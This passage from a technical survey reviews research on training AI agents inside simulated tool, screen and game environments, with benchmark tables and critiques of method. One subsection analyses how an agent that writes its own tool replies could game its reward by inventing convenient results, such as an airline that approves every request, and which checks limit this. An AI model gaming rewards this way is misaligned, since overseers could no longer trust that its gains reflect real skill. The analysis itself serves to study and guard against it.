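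The lookups probably do not explain the whole difference, because this simulator could also run short programs to compute its replies, and its scores fell when it could not. The method also needs the real environment to be running, so it cannot replace one in training. But it does show that the specially trained simulator lacked the environment's data. Training can teach a model how an airline's booking system behaves in general, but not which customer booked which flight.

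A full description at the start is not enough, because the agent's actions change the state. Deleting a file on a real terminal often produces no output, yet a later attempt to open the file must fail. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, handle this with a separate record of the current state, which their simulator updates after every action, much as Moonshot's did for Kimi K2. They also use old recordings to compile a reference book of the environment's rules and past replies. Without further training, the model's replies were closer to the real ones than those of a model with an ordinary prompt. More of the agent's simulated actions were also still valid when Long and colleagues replayed them in two real text-based environments.

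## EnvACE and next-state training: the agent's own weights supply the environment

Some researchers have dropped the separate simulator, which is one more model to build and run, and let the agent's own weights supply the environment. In EnvACE, published in August 2026, one model makes a tool call, writes the reply that the tool might have sent, and continues from there. In another experiment with Qwen-AgentWorld, a model was trained only to predict replies and did better as an agent afterwards. Web search is the simplest case of the idea, because a model can often recall the fact it is looking for.

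### Self-Search RL: search results from the model's own memory

In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions in a single generation. They prompted the model to reason, write a query when it lacked a fact, write the top search results itself, and repeat until it could answer. Unlike ZeroSearch's simulator, which was given the correct answer, the model has to remember it.

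Before any training, Fan and colleagues measured how much the 8-billion-parameter Llama model could recall by asking it each question in Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions, 1,024 times. It gave at least one right answer to 87.2 percent of the questions, about two and a half times the share it got right on a single attempt. Choosing the most common answer to each question improved only slightly on a single attempt. The model often had the knowledge but did not produce it reliably, which left room for training to help.

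The reward comes from an answer key. A correct answer in the required format earns 1, a correct answer in the wrong format 0.9, a wrong answer in the right format 0.1, and anything else 0. The update leaves out the search results, as in ZeroSearch, and this helped even though the model had written them. The answer key also discourages the model from inventing documents that lead to wrong answers, because those answers earn at most 0.1.

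The best 3-billion-parameter self-search agent, which used no search engine, averaged 35.2 percent on six question sets, against 34.0 for the best ZeroSearch agent using Google. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were 43.1 and 41.5. Self-search beats training with outside sources only for models that had already learned to follow instructions, though Fan and colleagues write that it does so consistently. An agent trained by self-search from the 3-billion-parameter base model scored 30.5, below both ZeroSearch and Search-R1.

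They then replaced the self-written results with real ones, without further training. With up to three searches per question, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 30.2 to 47.9 and the smaller Llama model from 35.2 to 41.9, so the routine of searching mostly carried over. The larger Llama model fell from 43.1 to 35.5, perhaps because training had adapted it to documents in its own style, which differ from real ones.

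### EnvACE: one model in two roles

Tool calls are harder, because the model can't remember a booking that it never saw. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvACE*, have it make one up. In the notation used earlier, the policy π takes the place of the environment *E*, and each turn has two sampling steps:

*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *h*ₜ, act),  *ô*ₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, rehearse)

The same model performs both steps, and only the instruction changes. For example, it might write a request for a customer's reservation and then write the reservation itself. The training software adds both to the history, and the model chooses its next action as if the reservation had come from an external environment. Xu and colleagues call this world rehearsal.

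Self-Search RL trains only the model's reasoning, queries and answers. EnvACE also trains the replies. Every output in an attempt, whether a tool call or a rehearsed reply, receives the reward *R* for the whole attempt, minus a baseline for its role:

*A* = *R* − μ(role)

The baseline μ(role) is the average reward over all outputs the model produced in that role, across all attempts at the same task. Suppose the model makes four attempts. Two succeed with one tool call and a final answer, so each contains two acting outputs and one rehearsed reply. The other two fail after three tool calls and a final answer, so each contains four acting outputs and three rehearsed replies.

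Four of the 12 acting outputs belong to successful attempts, so the acting baseline is 4/12, or 0.33. Two of the eight rehearsed replies do, so the rehearsal baseline is 2/8, or 0.25. In a successful attempt, each acting output has an advantage of +0.67 and each rehearsed reply has +0.75. In a failed attempt, the advantages are −0.33 for acting outputs and −0.25 for rehearsed replies.

A single baseline averaged over all 20 outputs would be 0.30, and the advantages of the rehearsed replies would add up to −0.4. The update would then discourage rehearsed replies in general, only because the failed attempts had more calls. Separate baselines make the advantages in each role add up to zero. If every attempt had the same number of calls, the two baselines would be equal, so separating them would change nothing.

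### Where the tasks came from, and what the comparison compares

Xu and colleagues took their training tasks from *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training agents with simulated tools. Zhang and colleagues started with 310,000 tool-use dialogues published by Nvidia and filtered out the faulty ones, first with fixed rules and then with GPT-5, which left 30,000. They used 8,000 of the more complex dialogues for reinforcement learning. A language model had written the dialogues, including the tools' replies, so there was no working software behind the tools.

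CM2's own simulator covers more than 5,000 tools. If the agent's call exactly matches one in the recorded dialogue, the simulator returns the recorded reply. Otherwise, a 30-billion-parameter model writes a new reply, using the recorded ones as examples.

In EnvACE's main comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.2 percent on *τ²-Bench* after standard GRPO training and 36.7 percent after EnvACE training. Xu and colleagues do not state what answered the tool calls in the GRPO run. Since the training tasks came without executable tools, those replies were almost certainly also simulated, most likely by something like CM2's simulator. If so, the 5.5-point difference measures the advantage of one kind of simulation over another and doesn't show how EnvACE compares with the same training on real software.

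Xu and colleagues also tested a variant with separate weights for acting and rehearsal, and the agent scored 35.5. Sharing the weights added only 1.2 points to that score, although it is central to their explanation that practice at writing replies teaches the same weights how tools behave. Most of the gain must come from something else, perhaps from the model that writes the replies also learning during training.

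### Results against agents trained in running software

EnvACE also compares its agents with other published agents. EnvScaler and AWM generate environments as programs and run them. Simulator-8B is an agent from Simia. VitaBench covers services such as food delivery and travel, and the last column averages the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Berkeley function calling (v4) | *τ²-Bench* | VitaBench | Average |
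|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 44.04 | 30.0 | 11.4 | 28.48 |
| EnvACE-8B | 46.04 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 32.91 |
| EnvScaler-8B | 47.07 | 32.9 | 15.8 | 31.92 |
| AWM-14B | 47.32 | 30.7 | 19.6 | 32.54 |
| Simulator-8B | 19.78 | 38.5 | 1.8 | 20.03 |

EnvACE has the highest average, one point ahead of EnvScaler, the best 8-billion-parameter rival that was trained in executable environments and has a full set of scores. All of that lead comes from *τ²-Bench*'s airline tasks, where EnvACE scored 44.0 and EnvScaler 34.5, a difference of about five tasks if the set still has 50. ScaleEnv-8B, also trained in executable environments, has no Berkeley scores and so no average, but it scored 38.5 on *τ²-Bench* and 15.0 on VitaBench, slightly more than EnvACE on the two combined. So EnvACE roughly matched these agents without running any tools, which is notable for such a simple method. But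 the rivals also differ in their training tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the environment.

The gains from such training can be narrow. Simulator-8B did well on the airline and shop tasks that Simia had simulated, but did far worse on the Berkeley test than the model it was trained from. EnvACE improved on all three benchmarks.

The gains were uneven across model sizes. The average score rose by 4.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 2.4 for the 1.7-billion model and only 0.6 for the 4-billion model, whose score on the Berkeley test's multi-turn tasks fell from 37.25 to 29.63. Xu and colleagues tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

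The trained agent could also rehearse before acting on the real tools. It played through the task, assessed each rehearsal, summarised the lessons and then made one real attempt. Two rehearsals raised its score on *τ²-Bench* from 31.4 to 38.0. When the untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the replies in the rehearsals instead, the score reached only 32.2, which suggests that training had made the rehearsals more useful.

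The agent that starts at 31.4 in the rehearsal tests scores 36.7 in the main results, however. The main results average four runs, while the rehearsal tests were single runs with more random sampling. This change in how the agent was run moved its score by about as much as EnvACE's whole gain over GRPO. The GRPO comparison is still fair because both agents used the same settings, but small differences deserve little weight. For example, two of the tested procedures are identical when there is only one rehearsal, yet they scored 42.12 and 40.12 on the Berkeley multi-turn tasks, so the 1.2 points from sharing weights could easily be noise.

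### Could the model invent convenient replies?

A model that writes its own tool replies and earns a reward for success could cheat, for example by simulating an airline that approves every request. EnvACE is more exposed to this than systems with a separate simulator, because its updates make the replies that led to high scores more likely.

The main protection is that the criteria for success come from outside the model being trained. GPT-5 wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each turn of the recorded dialogues, for about $0.10 per dialogue. One question is whether the agent suggested cheaper options after a van turned out to exceed the customer's $500 budget. Each question has a weight, and in CM2 the reward is the weighted share of questions passed, averaged over the turns. In EnvACE, a separate 30-billion-parameter model acts as the judge. If the recorded agent refused to change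 a basic economy ticket, the checklist will probably include whether the new agent also refused, so a rehearsed reply that approves the change brings no reward.

This protection has gaps. Some questions test whether the agent obtained a particular fact from a tool. If the agent looks up the wrong reservation but the rehearsed reply contains the right fact anyway, it can pass. A question about the call's arguments would catch the mistake, but GPT-5 may not have written one. Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-5 to assume that tool calls do not fail, so an agent gains little from rehearsing a realistic failure, and its imagined tools may become more reliable than real ones.

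The rehearsal prompt provides a second limit. It requires the model to check that the call is correctly formatted, the tool exists and the arguments are valid, and to return an error if any of these checks fails. Otherwise the model should reuse the recorded result of a similar call or write one consistent with the records, without adding hints. Xu and colleagues describe this prompt as part of the rehearsal before real attempts. But it closely resembles CM2's simulator prompt and refers to the agent as "the RL model", so they probably used something similar in training. A small penalty also discourages drift from the starting model, though its coefficient is only a tenth of the one in CM2.

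Xu and colleagues did not measure how often rehearsed replies match those of working tools, so it is unclear how well these limits held. The better scores on *τ²-Bench* are reassuring because real code answers the calls there, and an agent that had come to depend on convenient replies would have done worse. But the scores could have risen even if such replies had wasted part of the training.

An example from Xu and colleagues shows that a rehearsal can be useful without being accurate. A customer asks to change a basic economy flight. The agent rehearses the change, predicts that it would fail, and looks up the reservation instead. In the original *τ-bench*, the tool allows such changes even though the rulebook forbids them. If the newer version's tool also allows them, the prediction was right about the rules but wrong about the software, although Xu and colleagues add that the call also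 lacked required information, which could have made it fail anyway. That kind of error helps on a test of obeying rules but would hurt an agent whose job was to find out what the software allows.

The training loop included no external simulator or executable environment, as the published model's page, Team-ACE's *EnvACE-Qwen3-8B*, states. The training still depended on outside material, including the recorded dialogues, GPT-5's checklists and a judge almost four times the agent's size.

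### Predicting replies as training for an agent

EnvACE still trains a model on whole tasks, but the second experiment, described in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, does not. The Qwen team trained an internal version of its 35-billion-parameter model only to predict the next observation, using the same reinforcement learning as for the simulator, with a reward for matching the real reply. Each training example was a single prediction, with no tool calls and no task to complete. The team then tested the model as an agent without any further training.

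| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 33.25 | 39.55 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 64.47 | 67.86 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing faults in software) | 42.18 | 47.42 |
| WideSearch, F1 by cell | 33.38 | 46.17 |
| Claw-Eval (OpenClaw tasks) | 53.60 | 64.88 |
| QwenClawBench (OpenClaw tasks) | 39.76 | 49.43 |
| Berkeley function calling (v4) | 62.29 | 71.25 |

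The scores rose on all seven benchmarks, some by a wide margin, but the model had very probably trained on agent tasks already, so prediction improved an existing agent rather than turning a chatbot into one. The starting model had been through general fine-tuning, and the Qwen team mentions elsewhere that the fine-tuning data for its general models included agent trajectories from all seven environments. Without such training, it would be hard to explain the model's starting score of 64.47 on SWE-Bench Verified, where an agent has to find and edit the right files over many steps.

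It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from learning to predict specifically. The experiment only compares the model before and after this training, with no control model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on other single-turn problems, such as mathematics or questions about long documents. The Qwen team points out that predicting a reply requires reasoning, knowledge, following instructions and handling long contexts. All of these help an agent, and other exercises can train them too.

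The team calls the last three benchmarks out of domain, meaning the prediction data contained nothing similar. That label is convincing for OpenClaw but less so for the Berkeley test, because the prediction data covered tool servers and web search. The largest gain on the Berkeley test, from 67.5 to 83.0, came on its web search tasks.

The model's reasoning provides more direct evidence. On Terminal-Bench, the model sometimes predicted what a command would do before running it. These predictions were right 69.9 percent of the time before the training and 78.3 percent after it. One task was to repair a mail server that was rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model wrongly expected the server to route a message before checking whether the recipient existed, so it kept changing the routing until time ran out. After the training, it expected the check to come first,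 added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients, and passed. This is a single example selected by the team, but it shows how better prediction could lead to better actions.

The team describes prediction as a warm-up for later reinforcement learning on agent tasks but did not test that sequence. It would be worth testing, because the gains from prediction and from ordinary training might not add up. The released Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench at the start of the OpenClaw experiment. The unfinished internal version scored 64.88 and 49.43 after learning to predict. Prediction may thus have brought the internal version roughly to where ordinary training had already taken the released one.

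Other work gives some reason to think they add up, at least partly. In *From Word to World*, agents with such a warm-up were still ahead after reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) proposes the same order, with next-state training before rewards for task success. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also cites an experiment by Shrivastava and colleagues in which having an agent predict terminal output during reinforcement learning roughly doubled its performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That agent was acting in a terminal as it learned, so the result is better evidence for adding prediction to practice than for replacing practice with prediction.

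### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. This theorem is often cited in support of this approach. The proof shows how to recover the agent's predictions from its choices alone, without looking at its weights.

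Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability *P*. An agent must choose between two goals, either that the door opens on at most 30 of the next 100 pulls or that it opens on more than 30. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal. If we repeat the choice with other cut-offs, we can roughly estimate *P* from the cut-off at which the agent switches goals. An agent that chooses well must therefore hold information about *P* in some form.

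The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, fixed probabilities and at least two actions, and every state can be reached from every other;
- the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation;
- for every goal of up to *n* steps in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

If *P̂* is the recovered estimate of the probability that an action leads to a given state, its error is limited by:

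|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when *n* is 11 and 0.07 when *n* is 101. Agents that can manage longer sequences of goals must therefore contain more accurate models. Agents that consider only the immediate result of their next action do not need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

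Language-model agents do not meet these assumptions, since they choose actions partly at random and never see the database behind a tool. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents and environments, and to less general agents.

Both results show that ability implies knowledge. If an agent succeeds at many long tasks, it has a model of its environment, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. Neither implies that a model trained to predict will succeed at tasks. It also needs a goal and a way to choose actions that achieve it, and Richens and colleagues note that an agent could know its environment well and still fail because it plans badly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* nevertheless cites their theorem when it argues that an agent able to predict an environment's reply should in principle do no worse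 than one that cannot. That may be true, but the theorem does not establish it, so the case for training agents on prediction has to rest on experiments.

The theorem is also limited for EnvACE because it implies only that an agent has a model of the environment in which it succeeds. An agent that succeeds with rehearsed tools would have a model of those tools, including any mistakes in them that help it succeed. The agent would need to succeed broadly with real tools before the theorem implied that it had a model of them, and EnvACE-8B still fails nearly two-thirds of the tasks on *τ²-Bench*.

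## WM-R1, Dreamer 4 and Genie 3: learned models of screens and game worlds

The simulators described so far produce text, even when they simulate a phone or a website. But many agents take an image of the screen as input and respond by clicking at a particular point, swiping or typing. Training such an agent in simulation requires a world model that generates the image that would follow each action. The training loop is otherwise the same.

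A picture of a screen contains things that a text list of its elements may leave out, such as an unlabelled icon or the gap between two buttons. The picture is also harder to generate correctly. For example, when the agent opens a menu, the document behind it must not change, and a click just beside a button must do nothing. WM-R1 handles this by having a model write the next screen as code. AutoGUIWorld has an image generator edit the previous screenshot, and Dreamer 4 and Genie 3 generate video one frame at a time.

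### WM-R1: phone screens written as code

In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026) trained phone agents by reinforcement learning without running a phone. Their screen model, Code2World, has eight billion parameters, which stay fixed while the agents train. It takes the current screenshot and the agent's action and generates a web page that looks like the next phone screen. A browser with no visible window then renders the page as an image in about 1.1 seconds.

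The agent can also call Code2World while reasoning, to preview an action before committing to it. In one example, the agent needs to click a search bar and guesses a point too far to the right. The predicted screen shows no change, so the agent previews a click further left, sees a cursor appear in the search bar, and commits to that click. The paper is unclear about how much of a task the agent plays out in training. The text describes attempts of up to 15 steps, but the pseudocode ends an attempt at the first action the agent commits to, in which case Code2World would simulate only the previews.

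Han and Qian took 2,000 tasks from three public collections of phone use, using only tasks that the untrained model solved between 5 and 80 percent of the time. Each task includes a real first screenshot and a reference solution. One collection comes from the makers of Code2World, so the screen model had probably trained on some of the same apps.

The reward has three parts:

*R* = 1.0 × success + 0.5 × length + 0.1 × previews

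GPT-4o compares the attempt with the reference solution, looks at the last predicted screen, and sets the success part to 1 or 0. It agreed with human judges on 93.5 percent of 200 test cases. The length part depends on *d*, the fraction by which an attempt exceeds its step budget. For a successful attempt, it is 0.5 − 0.5*d*, with a minimum of 0.1. If the budget is six steps and the agent takes nine, *d* is 0.5 and the length part is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for exactly six steps. A failed attempt gets a negative score, which is lower if the agent gave up early.

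The preview part uses the same formulas, with the group's average number of previews as the budget. For successful attempts, the formula always favours fewer previews, although Han and Qian describe it as discouraging both too many and too few. During training, the agent's previews fell from about 4.2 to 1.8 per attempt. Han and Qian interpret this as the agent learning when a preview is worthwhile, but the reward would have pushed the number down even without such learning.

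The agents were tested on three benchmarks. AndroidWorld sets tasks in live Android apps and judges success mostly by the resulting state. GUI-Odyssey covers tasks that move between apps, and AndroidControl tests whether the agent picks the right type of action and the right place on the screen. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | AndroidWorld | GUI-Odyssey | AndroidControl, action | AndroidControl, place |
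|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 15.2 | 8.5 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| 3B, previews without training | 20.6 | 14.2 | 78.5 | 72.3 |
| 3B, ordinary GRPO (UI-R1) | 18.6 | 11.3 | 85.6 | 78.4 |
| 3B, WM-R1 | 29.5 | 22.8 | 89.2 | 82.4 |
| 7B, before training | 22.4 | 12.3 | 79.8 | 74.1 |
| 7B, previews without training | 28.7 | 19.6 | 82.5 | 77.6 |
| 7B, ordinary GRPO (UI-R1) | 30.8 | 21.5 | 87.4 | 81.2 |
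| 7B, live Android (MobileGUI-RL) | 30.0 | 20.8 | 85.8 | 79.5 |
| 7B, WM-R1 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 93.5 | 87.8 |

WM-R1 scores highest on every benchmark. On the two with long tasks, it beats ordinary GRPO by 9.0 to 11.5 points. AndroidWorld is the better test of transfer because part of the training data came from GUI-Odyssey.

The ordinary GRPO baseline, UI-R1, trained on recorded attempts and never used a phone, according to Han and Qian's own account of the costs. Comparing against it therefore shows the advantage of a simulated environment over fixed recordings. Han and Qian nevertheless introduce GRPO as a method that needs a live phone, and they blame UI-R1's early loss of variety on the unpredictability of real phones. MobileGUI-RL, which used a live Android system and scored 30.0 on AndroidWorld, provides the comparison with real training.

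WM-R1's agents also preview their actions during the test, which its rivals do not. Previews alone raised the untrained 7B model's score from 22.4 to 28.7. Han and Qian did not test the trained agent with previews switched off, but a version without the written reasoning in which the previews take place scored 34.6. Training on predicted screens therefore probably accounts for a gain of a few points over UI-R1, and previews for much of the rest. WM-R1's score of 39.8 may also be slightly inflated, because the paper compares training settings on AndroidWorld and the chosen settings have exactly that score there.

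### AutoGUIWorld: screenshots from an image generator

Code2World covers only phones. In *AutoGUIWorld*, Tencent's Hunyuan AI Data Team (October 2026) used a general image generator, gpt-image-2, to draw the screens of Ubuntu, Windows and macOS computers and the Chrome browser. The agent never acts in these generated screens. It learns by imitating finished examples, as in the first stage of Simia, and interacts with an environment only when the team tests it on real software.

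To make an example, the system chooses an operating system, a visual style and a set of open windows, and the image generator draws the opening screenshot. A language model writes a task that suits the screenshot. A planner then lists all the actions in advance, along with the change each one should cause. For every step, another model turns the planned change into a drawing instruction, which the image generator follows to edit the current screenshot. A separate model finds the point to click, and a quality check removes faulty steps.

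This produced 79,266 training steps, which the team used to fine-tune Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The table shows its average score in running software before and after.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (Ubuntu) | 361 | 33.0 | 40.8 |
| Windows Agent Arena | 154 | 19.4 | 27.9 |
| macOSWorld | 231 | 28.1 | 45.0 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 143 | 14.0 | 32.2 |

The gains include ordinary office work. On OSWorld, the agent's scores rose by 8.5 points for spreadsheets and 12.8 for presentations, and on the Windows benchmark its word processor score rose by 26.3 points. It also improved in VS Code, a code editor. On ScienceBoard, it completed 46 tasks, up from 20, and half of the additional tasks were in one program, the calculator KAlgebra.

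Chrome scores fell instead, from 39.0 to 26.0 on OSWorld and from 11.2 to zero on Windows. Chrome supplied 44 percent of the training steps, more than any other environment, so a shortage of examples can't explain the drop. The agent may have learned habits from the generated pages that don't work on real websites, but the paper does not establish the cause.

The Hunyuan AI Data Team also trained the same model on 350,000 examples from AgentNet, a collection of human demonstrations on real computers. The agent trained on generated screens did better on all four benchmarks, scoring 32.2 against 16.8 on ScienceBoard. This is good evidence that generated screenshots can be useful, but weaker evidence that they are better than real ones. The two agents ran under different settings, and the generated examples also contain the planner's knowledge of how to do each task, which may exceed that of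 the human demonstrators.

A model audited 42,526 of the generated desktop steps and found that the new screen contradicted the action in 3 percent. Most of these contradictions followed typing, dragging or scrolling. For example, the screen might show a different command from the one the agent had typed. The examples contain almost no obstacles, and nearly every one ends in success, so an agent that imitates them gets little practice at recovering from its mistakes.

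### Dreamer 4: learning Minecraft from recordings

The picture in a game changes many times a second, while the screen in phone and office software usually changes only after an action. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft, where players gather materials and make tools, without letting it interact with the game during training. They had 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the mouse movements, key presses and game events for each recording. The agent sees only the picture and uses a mouse and keyboard. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond.

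Training has three stages. In the first, one network learns to compress each frame into a short list of numbers, and a second learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. It learns by repairing damaged frames. With *q* between 0 and 1, the network receives

damaged frame = (1 − *q*) × noise + *q* × true frame

and has to recover the true frame. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise (*q* = 0) and moves towards *q* = 1. Small steps give better pictures but take longer. A standard design with 64 steps managed only 0.8 frames per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. Hafner and colleagues trained the network to make larger jumps accurately, so that four steps are enough, and with other changes it reaches 21 frames per second.

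In the second stage, the model also learns to predict which action the human player took and whether that action completed one of 20 small tasks, such as mining iron ore or making a pickaxe. This produces a reward model and an agent that imitates the recorded players. The team used only relevant clips to teach the agent its actions, but trained its game predictions on ordinary play, because a model that saw mostly successes would predict success too often. WebWorld, the web simulator, also tended to predict success too often.

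Reinforcement learning comes in the third stage, which Hafner and colleagues call imagination training. The model starts from a recorded moment and continues it, with the agent choosing the actions and the frozen world model supplying the frames. The reward model scores the result. Because an imagined sequence is short, another part of the network estimates the reward that would come after it ends. The return at step *t* combines the two:

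*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ[(1 − λ)*v*ₜ + λ*R*ₜ₊₁]

Here *r*ₜ is the predicted reward, *v*ₜ is the estimate of future reward, and λ sets how much weight the imagined continuation gets. The update makes an action more likely if its return is at least as high as the estimate and less likely if it is lower, while a penalty keeps the agent close to the human style of play. γ is 0.997, so at 20 frames per second a reward counts half as much if it comes 11.5 seconds later. This horizon is far too short for a 20-minute search, so the researchers wrote a fixed sequence of 25 instructions, from chopping wood to mining diamonds, to guide the agent during the test.

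They then ran each agent in 1,000 games of real Minecraft, each lasting an hour. The table gives the percentage of games in which the agent obtained each item.

| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | Imitation, starting from the world model | After imagination training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
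| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Learning to predict the game helped a lot even before any reinforcement learning. An agent built on the world model made a stone pickaxe in 89.4 percent of games, more often than one built on Gemma 3, a general model from Google with far more training. This resembles the finding that next-state training improves text agents. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then helped mainly with later items, which agents trained only by imitation rarely obtained. It raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 percent and cut the average time to make one from 17 minutes to about 13. The agent obtained diamonds, the result that attracted the most attention, in seven of every 1,000 games.

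None of these agents practised in the real game, so the table can't show how much of the benefit of real practice the simulation captured. Earlier agents found diamonds after practising in Minecraft itself. One needed 194,000 hours of play in addition to its human recordings. Dreamer 3, the previous version, needed 1,400 hours and no recordings, but it had a simpler way of making tools.

World models may come to need fewer recordings that include the user's actions. Hafner and colleagues trained a world model on all their video but gave it the matching actions for only 100 hours. Its predictions scored 85 percent as well on one measure of picture accuracy as they did with all the actions, and equally well on another. A world model might therefore learn much about an environment from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful than logs of clicks and key presses.

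### SIMA 2 in worlds made by Genie 3

Dreamer 4's model simulates one game, while Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates a new world from a text description and lets a user move through it. Its developers, Ball and Spencer (2025), report in *Genie 3* that it responds in real time at 24 frames per second. Google DeepMind has both tested and trained its game-playing agent SIMA 2 in these worlds.

SIMA 2 is a version of the language model Gemini that watches the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained it without Genie 3, first on recordings of people playing commercial games and then by reinforcement learning in actual games and research environments.

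The team then tested the agent in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds. It could find its way to places and objects they named, although it had learned only in games. They give examples from this test but no success rate.

In a separate experiment, SIMA 2 trained further inside Genie 3 on tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. The agent attempted the tasks, another Gemini model watched the videos and scored them from 0 to 100, and the agent learned from its scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more.

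As for **improvement elsewhere**, the trained agent also beat the original on most tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, in natural landscapes where it had not practised. But Genie 3 generated those landscapes too, and Gemini scored the agent's attempts. The experiment therefore shows only that practice carries over between kinds of scenery from one generator. It is still unknown whether the practice would help in an ordinary game, where fixed code decides what happens. The SIMA Team present the experiment as a preliminary first example.

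SIMA 2's most convincing self-improvement took place in a real game, ASKA, a Viking survival game that was new to the agent. At first it got passing scores on fewer than a quarter of a set of tasks, and eventually it passed them all. After broader practice in the game, it could build a shelter within an hour with a person giving it instructions. The shelter's existence can be checked in the game itself, which is not possible in any generated world.

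Google announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, in late October 2026. It adds sound and more realistic movement, but only selected testers have access (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). Outside researchers have therefore had little chance to test whether it is better for training agents.

### How long the worlds last and what they cost

Chu and colleagues treat predicting one step and simulating many consistent steps as separate levels of ability, and visual models are much better at the first. Dreamer 4's world model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, though that is at least six times as long as the memory of the earlier Minecraft models that Hafner and colleagues compared it with. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a small wall, compared with five in the best earlier model, which tended to fill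 in large structures that the player had not built. But items in the player's inventory still sometimes change on their own, and the agent's average route to an iron pickaxe lasts more than 80 times as long as the model's memory. Imagination training still works because each sequence starts from a real recorded moment and the tasks are short.

Genie 3 retains what it has shown for about a minute, according to Beebom's *Google's New Genie 3 AI Lets You Create Interactive Worlds*, while worlds from its predecessor lasted only 10 to 20 seconds. Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift in Genie 4, according to Popular AI's *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (2026).

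A minute may be enough for walking to a mushroom, but office work depends on facts that stay fixed for much longer and are often off screen. Code2World predicts each phone screen from only the current screenshot and action. If an agent sets an alarm for seven, visits the calendar and returns to the clock, the model has no record of the alarm and may draw the clock without it. A text simulator can at least use the history of earlier steps. AutoGUIWorld partly avoids this problem by giving the overall plan and a summary of the completed steps to the model that writes its drawing instructions. This is possible only because the planner has fixed every action in advance.

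WM-R1's 7B agent trained in 11.2 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, and generating screens took a little under half of that time. MobileGUI-RL took 36.5 hours on the same chip and also needed a live Android system. UI-R1, which uses no environment, took 7.8 hours. A screen model can save time when training phone agents because phones are slow to run and reset.

For games the advantage is less clear. Dreamer 4's world model runs at about the speed of Minecraft on one H100, an expensive data-centre chip, while the game itself runs on a home computer. Training the model took between 256 and 1,024 of Google's own AI chips. Generating many sequences at once would be more efficient, but the stronger reason to use such a model is that some tasks, such as operating a robot in a kitchen, are dangerous or slow to practise in the real world. Hafner and colleagues write that more general models like Genie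 3 often need many chips to run a single scene in real time. They also point out that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, so an agent could not learn to type or use a menu there.

### From game worlds to office work

None of these experiments shows that skills learned in a generated game world transfer to office or programming work. Dreamer 4's agent was tested only in Minecraft, and SIMA 2's training in Genie 3 consisted mostly of finding things.

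The closest evidence comes from ordinary games, and it weakly suggests the opposite. After training SIMA 2 on games, the SIMA Team tested it and the original Gemini model on written questions. SIMA 2 scored 8.4 percent lower than the original on programming, 15.4 percent lower on mathematics and 19.5 percent lower on science, even though the team had mixed general material into the training to protect these abilities. The team calls the losses minor. The tests used single questions, so they could not detect whether SIMA 2 had gained something useful for long tasks, such as persistence or checking its progress.

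Skills do not transfer easily in the opposite direction either. Without game training, the larger Gemini Pro model completed only 7 percent of the SIMA Team's game tasks, despite careful prompting. AutoGUIWorld's agent improved at real spreadsheets and word processing, but it had learned from pictures of desktop software rather than games.

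## Simulation errors and the transfer of skill to real environments

A simulator can make errors that the agent doesn't notice, such as leaving a file out of a folder listing. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often this happens. AgentWorldBench scores the text of a simulator's replies, and EnvSimBench tests whether the simulator correctly identifies what an action changed. A simulator with a low score may still be good enough to train an agent, so it helps to compare these scores with how well the trained agents perform in real environments.

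### Comparing predicted replies with real ones

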